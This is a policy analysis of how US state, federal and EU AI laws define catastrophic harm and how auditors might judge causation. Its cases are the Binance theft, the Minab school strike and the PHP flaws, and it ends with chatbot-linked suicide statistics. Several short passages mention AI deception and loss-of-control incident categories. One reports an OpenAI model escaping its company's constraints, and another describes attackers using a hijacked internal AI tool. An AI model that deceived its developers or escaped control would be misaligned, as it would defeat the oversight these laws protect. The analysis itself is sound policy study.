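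Deception is the only kind of incident that the state laws count even when no harm results, and it is probably the hardest to verify. Someone has to judge whether the model was deceiving its developer rather than making an error, and then whether the episode demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. Legislators kept this trigger without a harm requirement, but added an injury requirement to another trigger that investigators could have checked from logs.

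The category for catastrophic risks that materialise is also ambiguous. Suppose someone uses a model to make a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but doctors contain the outbreak after 12 deaths. One official might conclude that a catastrophic risk materialised and caused some harm, while another might conclude that none materialised, because there were fewer than 51 victims.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

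New York's amended act uses California's definition but differs on when a developer must report. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident. New York will give it 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one did. Suppose doctors confirm 38 victims of a poisoning in the first week and trace another 20 cases to it over the next month. In California, a developer could argue that it discovered no incident until the count passed 50. In New York, it might have to report much earlier, once the suspected cases made a count above 50 likely.

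The New York act also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules to implement it. The office could presumably use this power to define "single incident" or "serious injury", which would help auditors more than another statute with the same wording. But causation will remain open to dispute, because the act preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor caused the harm.

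Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It restores the annual independent audits that California dropped. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* dates both the audits and the duty to report incidents to 2028. The industry group TechNet objected that the audits would force private firms to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). That is a fair description of deciding whether a risk is material, but less so of checking whether a company ran the tests it promised.

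US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk left out the single-incident condition, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. This would have avoided arguments about where one attack ends and the next begins, but it would also have made the definition far broader. AI agents that stole $3 million a day in small frauds would pass $1 billion within a year. An auditor would also have needed to know over what period to add up the losses, although Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the definition as precise.

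The draft was later split into 11 bills, and its safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. The new bill restored the single-incident condition and also covered help with cyber weapons, which would close part of the gap for human-directed attacks. The L.A. Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) notes that news of an OpenAI model escaping the company's constraints broke around the same time. The bill would make a loss of control reportable even if no one was hurt.

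The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", initially for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Disobeying a suspension could bring fines of up to $10 million a day. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Since a catastrophic risk is itself only a possibility of harm, a model that might help someone build a weapon in five years could arguably present an imminent catastrophic risk today. Officials could reach opposite decisions about suspending the same model if they disagreed about whether the risk or the harm has to be close.

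For the largest developers, the bill adds a test of acceptable risk. Licensed auditors would assess whether a company's safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This test addresses likelihood, which the state laws address only with the word "material". But auditors would also have to estimate the benefits, and the test could allow a more useful model to be more dangerous.

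As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office has acknowledged the bill would bring the California, New York and Illinois laws under federal control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only less stringent state laws, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January. The Trump administration has also tried to withhold broadband funding from states with AI laws it considers onerous, but Broadband Breakfast reported in June that this effort had stalled in the courts.

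### A threshold that protects the developer

In all of these laws and bills, a developer benefits when the harm falls below the threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, would reverse this by limiting liability for harm that meets the threshold. It defines "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights, that a frontier model "caused or materially enabled". A developer would not be liable for critical harm if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release.

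If a careless but not reckless developer's model causes an accident with 99 victims, the bill offers no protection and the families can sue under ordinary law, but with 100 victims the developer is immune. The developer's lawyers would therefore have a reason to find a hundredth victim and to argue that the model caused the harm, while the families' lawyers would argue the opposite.

SB 3444 also lacks a single-incident condition. This could expand developers' immunity, because they could try to combine many small harms into one critical harm, whereas the same omission in the Great American AI Act draft would have expanded their duties. SB 3444 covers accidents more broadly than SB 53, since it includes autonomous conduct that would be a crime of negligence if a human did it. A company can also qualify for immunity by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements. Illinois legislators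 passed SB 315 in May 2026, but SB 3444 has not become law so far.

| Law or bill | Casualties | Single incident? | Main consequence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 | Yes | Sets the scope of frameworks and reports | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 50 | Yes | Same, with faster incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
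| SB 315 (Illinois) | More than 50 | Yes | Same, with annual audits | Signed; main duties start in 2028 |
| Great American AI Act draft | More than 50 | No | Same, with audits every six months | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 | Yes | Same, with audits and emergency suspensions | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | 100 or more | No | Limits liability | Not enacted |

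All six set the financial threshold at $1 billion.

### The European Union's measurable tiers

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates "systemic risk" without giving a number of victims. It defines this as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. The act presumes a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes, so it covers more models.

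As a harm threshold, this would do worse than SB 53 on almost every part of the six-part test. No auditor can count damage to "society as a whole". The measurable part is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

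For each risk, a company that signs the code must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model. Where tiers don't suit a risk, it can use other criteria but must justify them.

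A company might define a tier as a model completing a simulated attack on a corporate network in at least 5 of 10 attempts, which auditors could check by rerunning the test. But the code doesn't fix the pass mark, so one company could choose 3 in 10 and another 9 in 10, and both tiers would be measurable. Regulators can challenge a company's justification, but they would be relying on their own judgement.

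The AI Act has a separate threshold for incidents, far lower than SB 53's for catastrophic harm. A "serious incident" is a malfunction of an AI system, or another incident involving one, that directly or indirectly leads to a single death or serious harm to someone's health. The term also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The code gives companies two days to make a first report on infrastructure disruption, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. Theft of a model's weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one gets hurt.

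When one death is enough to meet a threshold, auditors don't have to establish whether more than 50 people died. They still have to decide what caused the death, which is harder when the definition includes deaths caused "indirectly". If an AI dispatcher sends an ambulance to the wrong address and a patient dies of a heart attack, someone has to judge whether a prompt ambulance would have saved her. A mass-harm threshold can require dozens of such judgements for one event, and a few mistakes could change whether the event meets the threshold.

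### When a number helps

The best argument for a fixed number set by law is that companies cannot choose it. A legislature can decide on everyone's behalf that 51 casualties are a catastrophe, whereas a company that writes its own tiers has an incentive to set them just above its next model. A number also limits a law to disasters, which probably made these acts easier to pass. Disputes over events near the threshold are unavoidable, but many events will be far from it. Any reasonable method of counting would put an attack that kills 3 people below the threshold and one that kills 3,000 above it.

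The European approach is better suited to decisions made before anyone has died, because companies can test capabilities at that stage. Tiers can also apply to risks such as manipulation, where counting deaths would miss most of the harm. The low bar for incidents should give regulators far more to learn from. California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing annual summaries of incidents in 2027, but it may have very few to summarise because most categories require an injury.

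Tiers seem better for deciding whether to release a model, and a number seems better for deciding which disasters should lead to liability or a shutdown, where every company should face the same rule. A law could use both if a public body worked out which test results correspond to an unacceptable risk of mass casualties, much as the EPA did with arsenic and disease. SB 53 and the European code both leave that step to each developer.

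## Judging whether a past event crossed the threshold

An auditor who applies SB 53's threshold to a past event has to set the event's boundary, count the casualties and losses, work out what the model did, choose a causal rule, and check the event against the act's list of conduct and its exclusions. The act leaves choices open at every step. Three events from 2026 show how much those choices matter: the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and two security flaws in the programming language PHP. SB 53 may not legally apply to any of them, so applying it here is only an exercise.

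### One incident or many

California law requires the state's system for reporting critical safety incidents to record "the date" of each one, but many incidents don't have a single date. Suppose a computer worm spreads through 30 hospitals over ten days and causes two patient deaths at each. An auditor who groups harm by its cause will find one incident with 60 deaths, which crosses the threshold. Grouping by hospital gives 30 incidents with two deaths each, and limiting each incident to 72 hours might give 25 deaths in the worst three days, so neither of these methods would put the worm over the threshold.

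Insurers have gone to court over whether linked losses count as one event or several, with billions of dollars at stake. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center had about $3.5 billion of cover per "occurrence", and argued that the two plane strikes on 11 September 2001 were two occurrences. Courts found one occurrence under a policy form that defined the word. In 2004, a jury found two for nine insurers whose form did not define it. Reinsurers often avoid such disputes with an "hours clause", which combines all the losses from one storm within a set period, such as 72 hours.

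With AI, one fault can cause harm in many places at once. If a bad update led 500 companies' AI agents to destroy $3 million of data each, the total would be $1.5 billion, and the shared fault would be a good reason to call it one incident. But if 500 unconnected criminals each used the same model to steal $3 million, they would share only a tool, and most people would call that 500 crimes. A workable rule might be to add up all the harm from one fault or one group's plan, however many victims there are. SB 53 neither adopts nor excludes this rule.

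### Counting people

Auditors need a cut-off for delayed deaths. The US government's database of fatal road crashes includes a death only if it occurs within 30 days of the crash. California's Penal Code allows far longer. If a victim dies more than three years and a day after an attack, the law presumes that the killing was not criminal, though prosecutors can rebut this. Suppose an attack on a chemical plant kills 38 people within 30 days and 15 more by the end of the third year. The death toll is 38 with the 30-day cut-off and 53 with a cut-off of three years and a day.

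SB 53 reduces this problem by counting serious injuries as well as deaths. Someone who dies of burns in the fifth month was seriously injured from the start, so an auditor should already have counted them and shouldn't count them again when they die. Delay matters more for harms without early symptoms, such as those from some radiation exposures.

But "serious injury" needs a definition too, and an auditor could borrow one of several existing definitions. California's Penal Code includes concussions and broken bones in its definition of "serious bodily injury" for battery. A federal definition of the same phrase requires a substantial risk of death, extreme pain, obvious and lasting disfigurement, or lasting loss of function. If an attack on railway signals killed 5 people, permanently disabled 20 and left 30 with simple fractures, an auditor would count 55 casualties under California's definition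 and perhaps 25 under the federal one.

### Counting money

SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property", which is narrower than the total cost of an attack. If ransomware destroyed $150 million of machinery at a carmaker, which then spent $200 million restoring its data and lost $900 million of production, the full cost would be $1.25 billion. An auditor who counted only the machinery would reach $150 million, or $350 million if they treated the restored data as damaged intangible property. Lost production is business interruption, which insurers usually treat separately from property damage. An earlier draft of the bill referred to "damage to rights in money or property", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That wording might have made it slightly easier for a lawyer to argue that lost income counts.

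Auditors can count the loss from a theft before or after subtracting any money recovered. If thieves take $1.5 billion and the police recover $700 million a week later, the gross loss is above the threshold and the net loss is below it. The gross figure seems better, because a theft is still a loss of property even if the owner gets some of it back. Auditors can also use it at once, whereas the net figure can change for years. For similar reasons, they should value stolen cryptocurrency at its price when the thief took it.

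### Reconstructing what the model did

Three kinds of evidence can connect a model to a harm. The developer's logs record the user's prompts and the model's outputs, including any commands it ran. Account records help identify the user. Forensic reports on the victim's computers list the files and commands that did the damage, with timestamps that an investigator can match against the logs.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, remove the first two. An attacker who runs one on their own hardware leaves no record with the developer, so investigators may learn nothing unless they seize the machine. Resold access is almost as bad. If a reseller opens one account and passes on requests from thousands of strangers, the developer will have the text of the requests but not the senders' names. The reseller may also be a criminal, or may have kept no records.

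Auditors will find it easiest to attribute harm to models from companies that keep good logs. If a gang used a well-monitored commercial model to draft emails and an open-weight model to write the malware, the logs might contain only the emails.

### Three causal tests

Under the but-for test, a model caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the model. Suppose a man with no training in chemistry has been trying for months to make a poison gas. A model explains his mistake, and the gas kills 60 people. If he would otherwise have given up, the model is a but-for cause of all 60 deaths. But suppose two models had each given him the same correct answer. The deaths would still have happened without either one, so neither would count as a cause, which seems absurd.

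The material contribution test avoids that result, because a cause counts if it played more than a trivial part. The House of Lords applied this test in *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), where a steelworker got a lung disease from silica dust. Some of the dust came from a hammer that nobody then knew how to make safer, and some from grinders that his employer had failed to maintain. He couldn't prove that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from the grinders, but he won because that dust had materially contributed to his disease. Under this test, both models that corrected the poisoner would count as causes.

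SB 53's phrase "materially contribute" suggests the looser test, but California law gives an auditor reason to apply a stricter one. In the state's standard civil jury instructions, a "substantial factor" in causing harm must be more than remote or trivial, but need not be the only cause. The instructions usually add a but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

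Marginal contribution is how much the model added to what the attacker could have got elsewhere. If someone asked a model for the default password of a water pump, and the manual was on the first page of search results, the model only saved them a minute of searching. SB 53 excuses such help only if the information is available outside AI models. If three companies' models could all have explained a poisoner's mistake, none of the companies could excuse its model's help on the grounds that the other two models could have given it.

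Often no one can be sure whether an attack would have succeeded without the model. Suppose experts put the attackers' chance of success at 40% without the model and 60% with it. Assuming the model never caused an attack to fail, it was necessary in 20 of every 60 successful attacks, or a third. Any particular successful attack would therefore probably have succeeded without the model, even though the model increased the chance of success by half, which sounds material.

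The tests also require different evidence. For but-for causation, an auditor needs evidence about the attacker, such as abandoned attempts or messages in which he complained of being stuck. For material contribution, the auditor needs a chain of logs and forensic evidence linking the model's answer to the harm. Marginal contribution is the easiest to check by experiment, because two auditors can give the same task to people with only a search engine and compare results. But they would need the search results from the time of the attack, which may no longer be available.

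All three tests are harder to apply when a model's fault was failing to notice something. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes how the Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the software in its Coldcard bitcoin wallets. The tools missed a flaw that thieves used to steal more than $100 million. The tools did no harm compared with having no review, but if they replaced a careful human reviewer, they could have contributed to the whole loss.

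### Binance: a large loss and a hijacked tool

The attack on Binance took about five months, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), which summarises the company's 3 November report. In June, an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded tampered software, which exposed information about his role and colleagues. In September, the attackers posed as recruiters and got another employee to open a malicious coding assignment. On 20 October, they used this employee's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two other engineers' devices. One of these devices had permission to deploy software. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to run the script that emptied the wallets. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies it.

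The loss passes the money test on any reasonable count. The thieves took $6.3 billion, and Binance says it froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which leaves about $3.45 billion. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz's *Cyber Heist* reports that, soon after the theft, the analytics firm TRM Labs found $2.4 billion beyond the reach of the companies that can freeze digital coins. Customers ended up losing nothing, because Binance had replaced their assets by 13 November, according to Coin Insider's *Binance Co-CEO Apologizes for $6.3 Billion Hack*, but Binance's own money also counts as property. The $4.65 billion that customers withdrew in the first nine and a half hours after withdrawals reopened, according to The Block's *Binance*, doesn't count, because they were moving their own assets.

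The AI tool's role is less clear. The day after the theft, security experts saw no sign that the attackers had used AI, according to The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026). An auditor reporting that day would have found no AI involvement, and Binance's own report would have contradicted the finding within a week. Accounts of Binance's report also differ. The Block says the attackers used the tool to take over the engineers' devices, while The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) says they took over the engineers' wallets, which would tie the tool much more directly to the theft.

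Ori Segal, a security executive, argues that the other steps did not require a language model, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*. They relied on a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions. Attackers who could do all that, and who already controlled a computer inside the company, might well have reached the two engineers without the AI tool, so the tool may fail the but-for test. But the attackers did use it, and one of the devices it helped them reach had the permission they needed, so it probably passes the material contribution test.

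An auditor may not need to settle this, because the thieves seem to have been directing the attack, and that much human oversight probably puts the attack outside SB 53's list of conduct. The list also covers a model evading its user's control, but the thieves took that control from the user, so it would be a stretch to argue that the tool evaded it. The auditor would also have to find out which model powered the tool, and whether that model was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

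### Minab: many deaths and an unknown role

Two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The exact number is uncertain. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). In March, the mission's chair had put the number at more than 168 (UN News, 2026). Human Rights Watch cites an Iranian figure of at least 175, and matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets. Even the lowest of these counts is three times the threshold.

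The event's boundary matters more for another strike that day, in Lamerd, which killed 22 civilians according to the UN mission. US Central Command denies responsibility for it. On its own, the Lamerd strike would cross the threshold only if at least 29 survivors had serious injuries. An auditor who treated the whole opening assault as one incident would add the Lamerd casualties to those from Minab, and the total would cross the threshold.

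AI's role at Minab is mostly unknown. US forces were using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that combines data from more than 150 sources. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven contained Anthropic's Claude model, which ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. It is not public whether Claude did either for the school strike. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so the best accounts come from unnamed officials.

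Those officials told the Los Angeles Times that the data entered into Maven still labeled the school site as a military facility, and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Some staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and no one from the team reviewed the site.

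An auditor could defend almost any causal finding on these facts. The label was wrong before Maven processed it, so planners working by hand might have chosen the same target. But Maven cut hours of their work to minutes, and a slower process might have given someone time to notice the playground. Even if Maven contributed materially, Claude may not have, and SB 53 applies the causal test to the model rather than to the software around it.

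The act's list of conduct is another obstacle. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision in the AI-assisted Minab strike (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). That would normally count as human oversight, but an auditor could question whether it was "meaningful" if the person approving the strike had little time and trusted the software to catch mistakes.

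SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime, and that the White House and the State Department reject this finding. Under the laws of war, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The more carelessly officers relied on AI, the harder it may be to call the strike lawful and so exclude it under SB 53.

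### PHP: wide exposure and little confirmed loss

Around 70% of websites run PHP. Two flaws in it, announced on 21 October and together known as PHP2Shell, could let attackers run commands on vulnerable servers. Attempted attacks soon reached the millions, but by 24 October the PHP Foundation had seen none succeed, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* reports that researchers later found one group had used the flaws, along with another in Linux, to break into 25 servers in four countries. Property loss would have to average $40 million per server to reach the $1 billion threshold.

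Paying someone to update a server is neither damage to property nor loss of it, but an auditor who counted precautions like this could get a much larger number. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* cites a count of more than five million internet addresses running PHP. If fixing each took $200 of staff time, the total would be $1 billion. Britain also took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution. Even if the losses from break-ins grew, SB 53's single-incident condition would probably stop an auditor from adding up losses caused by unconnected attackers.

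AI contributed most clearly by helping to find the flaws and make them exploitable. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, people had suggested such attacks were possible as early as 2004, but researchers could not make one work. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. A researcher at Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, thought no human attacker could have exploited the problem. AI in general may therefore be a but-for cause of the working attacks. But the security company Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all found the flaws with AI help, apparently independently, so no single model was necessary.

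Those who found these flaws were also trying to get them fixed. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* reports that details leaked before the fix was ready, and that Amazon detected attacks before the announcement but could not explain how the attackers knew about the flaws. The attackers may have used the leak or found the flaws themselves, with or without AI.

In the case of the 25 servers, investigators found Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi among the hackers' tools, but AI's exact role is unclear. Anthropic may have logs if the hackers used Claude Code through its service. If they ran DeepSeek or Kimi on their own machines, those models' developers would have no logs. A security researcher told Information Age that confirmed break-ins usually surface weeks or months later, so more victims may come to light. SB 53 lets developers amend a report when they learn more, so a finding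 of little harm could change.

### What two careful auditors would conclude

Two auditors would probably agree that neither the Binance theft nor the PHP flaws met SB 53's definition. The Binance theft did not involve the required type of conduct, and the PHP flaws have not so far caused enough harm. Both auditors might decline to judge Minab. The casualty and loss figures in these cases are easy to compare with the thresholds because they are so far from them. A theft of $1.2 billion with half the money frozen would have been much harder to judge.

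| Event | Likely agreement | Likely disagreement | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance theft | More than $1 billion lost; attackers used an internal AI tool | Whether they needed the tool; whether a hijacked tool has evaded its user's control | The tool's logs from 20 October; a test of whether ordinary hacking methods would have reached the same devices |
| Minab strike | More than 50 deaths in one incident; the intelligence was outdated | Whether a frontier model contributed; whether human oversight was meaningful; whether the strike was lawful | The Pentagon's report; Maven's records for this target; a court ruling |
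| PHP flaws | Wide exposure; confirmed losses far below $1 billion so far | Whether finding a flaw contributes to later attacks; how long to wait before closing the case | Forensic reports from victims; the hackers' own computers |

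## Separating AI's effect from harm that would have happened anyway

Logs and forensic reports can connect a model to a single attack. Many harms leave no such event to trace, so an auditor can only compare how often the harm happens with its base rate, which is how often it would happen without AI. This comparison is difficult for both very common and very rare harms. More than a billion people use chatbots, and suicide is common enough among them that a thousand extra or prevented deaths could go unnoticed. Mass poisonings and billion-dollar cyberattacks are so rare that their rate could double and nobody could prove it for decades.

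### Suicide among chatbot users

OpenAI reported about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. At the global suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 108,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 1,080 deaths a year. Random variation would not hide a change of that size. If deaths are independent, their number typically varies from year to year by about the square root of the expected number, which here is about 330.

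SB 53's threshold applies to a "single incident", so separate suicides would not count towards it, however many there were. But 1,080 deaths is more than 20 times the act's figure of 50, and an auditor who knew the exact base rate would easily detect them.

Nobody knows the global suicide rate exactly. WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021* estimates 727,000 deaths that year, and IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives an age-adjusted rate of 8.9 per 100,000, which supports the global figure of 9. But the true total for 2021 could plausibly be anywhere from 692,000 to 800,000, or about 7% either side of the midpoint. WHO considers death registration good enough to estimate suicide rates directly in only 86 of 183 member states.

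ChatGPT's users also differ from the world's population. About a quarter of all people are under 15, and few of them die by suicide, so the rate among people old enough to have an account is closer to 12 per 100,000, which would make the expected number of deaths about 144,000. Rates also vary by region. In 2021 they ranged from 6.6 per 100,000 in South America to 11.1 in Europe, according to Our World in Data's *Suicide rate, 2000 to 2021*. Using a rate of 11 instead of 9 adds 24,000 expected deaths, which is 22 times the effect the auditor is looking for.

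Who chooses to use AI also affects how many suicides would be expected among users anyway. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily users were more often male, young, well educated, well paid and urban. Men die by suicide at more than twice the rate of women, which raises the expected number, while higher incomes may lower it.

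People in distress also seek out chatbots. About 24% of the US adults surveyed in *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* used language models for their mental health. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with mental health concerns who turn to AI for emotional support. Just over half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 15% had received no professional care. A high suicide rate among such users would not be evidence that chatbots harmed them, just as a high death rate in hospitals is not evidence that hospitals harm patients. Epidemiologists call this problem confounding. It is a much bigger obstacle than random variation because it doesn't shrink as the number of users grows.

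Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar estimate, according to Marketing Magazine's *How Many Suicides Because Of ChatGPT?*. He started from 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, assumed that 10% of those people talk to ChatGPT, and got 1,500. That figure is the number of users who die by suicide each week, and it can't be used to work out how many of them would have lived without ChatGPT.

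### What the companies can see

OpenAI can observe conversations, which are closer to the model's behaviour than deaths are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. With 1.2 billion weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.8 million people a week. This figure measures how many people are in distress when they use ChatGPT, and it would be the same if the model helped every one of them.

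The estimate is also sensitive to small errors. OpenAI accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases. If its detector wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 users, two-thirds of the 0.15% would be false positives. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. Ten months later, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still relied on the 0.15% figure.

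Companies have released more data on how well their models respond. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's October 2025 model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI's newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants in 2026. It found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide, though they would still help with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own death.

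The models have clearly improved on these tests, but nobody has worked out how many deaths a one-percentage-point change in score corresponds to. The tests also depend on judging whether a response is desirable, and OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with each other about this only 71% to 77% of the time.

Public databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute for company data. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how many people use the system, and how often each use causes harm. They searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a US user, or failed to discourage them. The count was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Only six of the 2025 entries described individual people.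 Three others were composites, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users, and these must account for nearly all of the increase. The totals rose mainly because of a change in what the database included, so an auditor would be wrong to conclude from them that chatbots had become thousands of times more harmful in a year.

Mengesha and colleagues propose that an analyst decline to give an estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. This is a good rule for auditors too, because two auditors could agree that the evidence was too weak to support an estimate even if they disagreed on the number.

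### Evidence of harm and of benefit

The evidence that chatbots can harm people is mostly individual accounts. The Wall Street Journal linked at least seven suicides to long ChatGPT conversations, according to Digital Trends, and people had filed at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o, an older model. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports from affected users and people close to them, including four that described a death by suicide. In a survey of 3,466 US adolescents cited by *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves.

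These accounts are strong evidence that chatbots sometimes contribute to suicides. But people who have been harmed are more likely to file a report than people who haven't, and nobody surveys the people who are alive because of a chatbot. So the accounts can't show whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent.

Surveys of the general population can include both groups but are too small to count suicides. At the US rate of 14.2 per 100,000, about three of the 20,847 adults whom Perlis and colleagues surveyed would die by suicide in a year. Their study therefore measured depressive symptoms instead. About 32% of daily AI users had at least moderate symptoms, compared with 26% of everyone else. After adjusting for age, income and similar factors, the researchers found that daily users had 29% higher odds of such symptoms. They caution that depression might lead people to use AI more,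 rather than the reverse.

The same team tested this in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), which used survey data to imitate an experiment. It compared the later symptoms of people who began with similar characteristics but different AI habits. On a 27-point depression scale, frequent users scored 0.18 points lower than the others (95% confidence interval from 0.94 points lower to 0.59 points higher). In the earlier survey, daily users had scored about one point higher than people who never used AI. That difference lies outside the new study's interval, though the two studies defined heavy use differently. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers as saying that confounding may explain the earlier finding.

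This is probably the best evidence against a large average effect. But only 16% of the original participants returned for follow-up, and the surveys ended in January 2025, before some of today's models existed. A change of less than half a point in average symptoms would also be compatible with a 1% rise or fall in suicides.

Chatbots may help some people. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* randomly assigned people to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or nothing for three weeks. Both chatbot groups had significantly fewer depressive symptoms than the group that got nothing. Because assignment was random, confounding can't easily explain the result. But a short feasibility trial can't show what happens to someone in crisis after months of daily use.

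Comparing national suicide rates before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would not isolate its effect. In the United States, the 988 crisis line had opened four months earlier. Scientific American reports that suicides among people aged 15 to 34 then ran 11% below the number researchers would have expected without the line, or more than 4,300 fewer deaths by the end of 2024. An analyst could mistakenly attribute that difference to ChatGPT, and even one who accounted for the crisis line would have trouble detecting a 1% effect alongside an 11% one.

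Better data exist, but they are held separately. OpenAI and its competitors know who used their models, for how long and roughly what they talked about, while governments hold death records. An independent research body could match the two without giving either side the other's files, then compare deaths among users with similar histories who happened to get different models or safeguards. Coroners could help by asking about the dead person's chatbot use. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died in February 2025, had written about her distress to ChatGPT for months, but NPR reports that her family learned of this only when a friend later asked to see her laptop.

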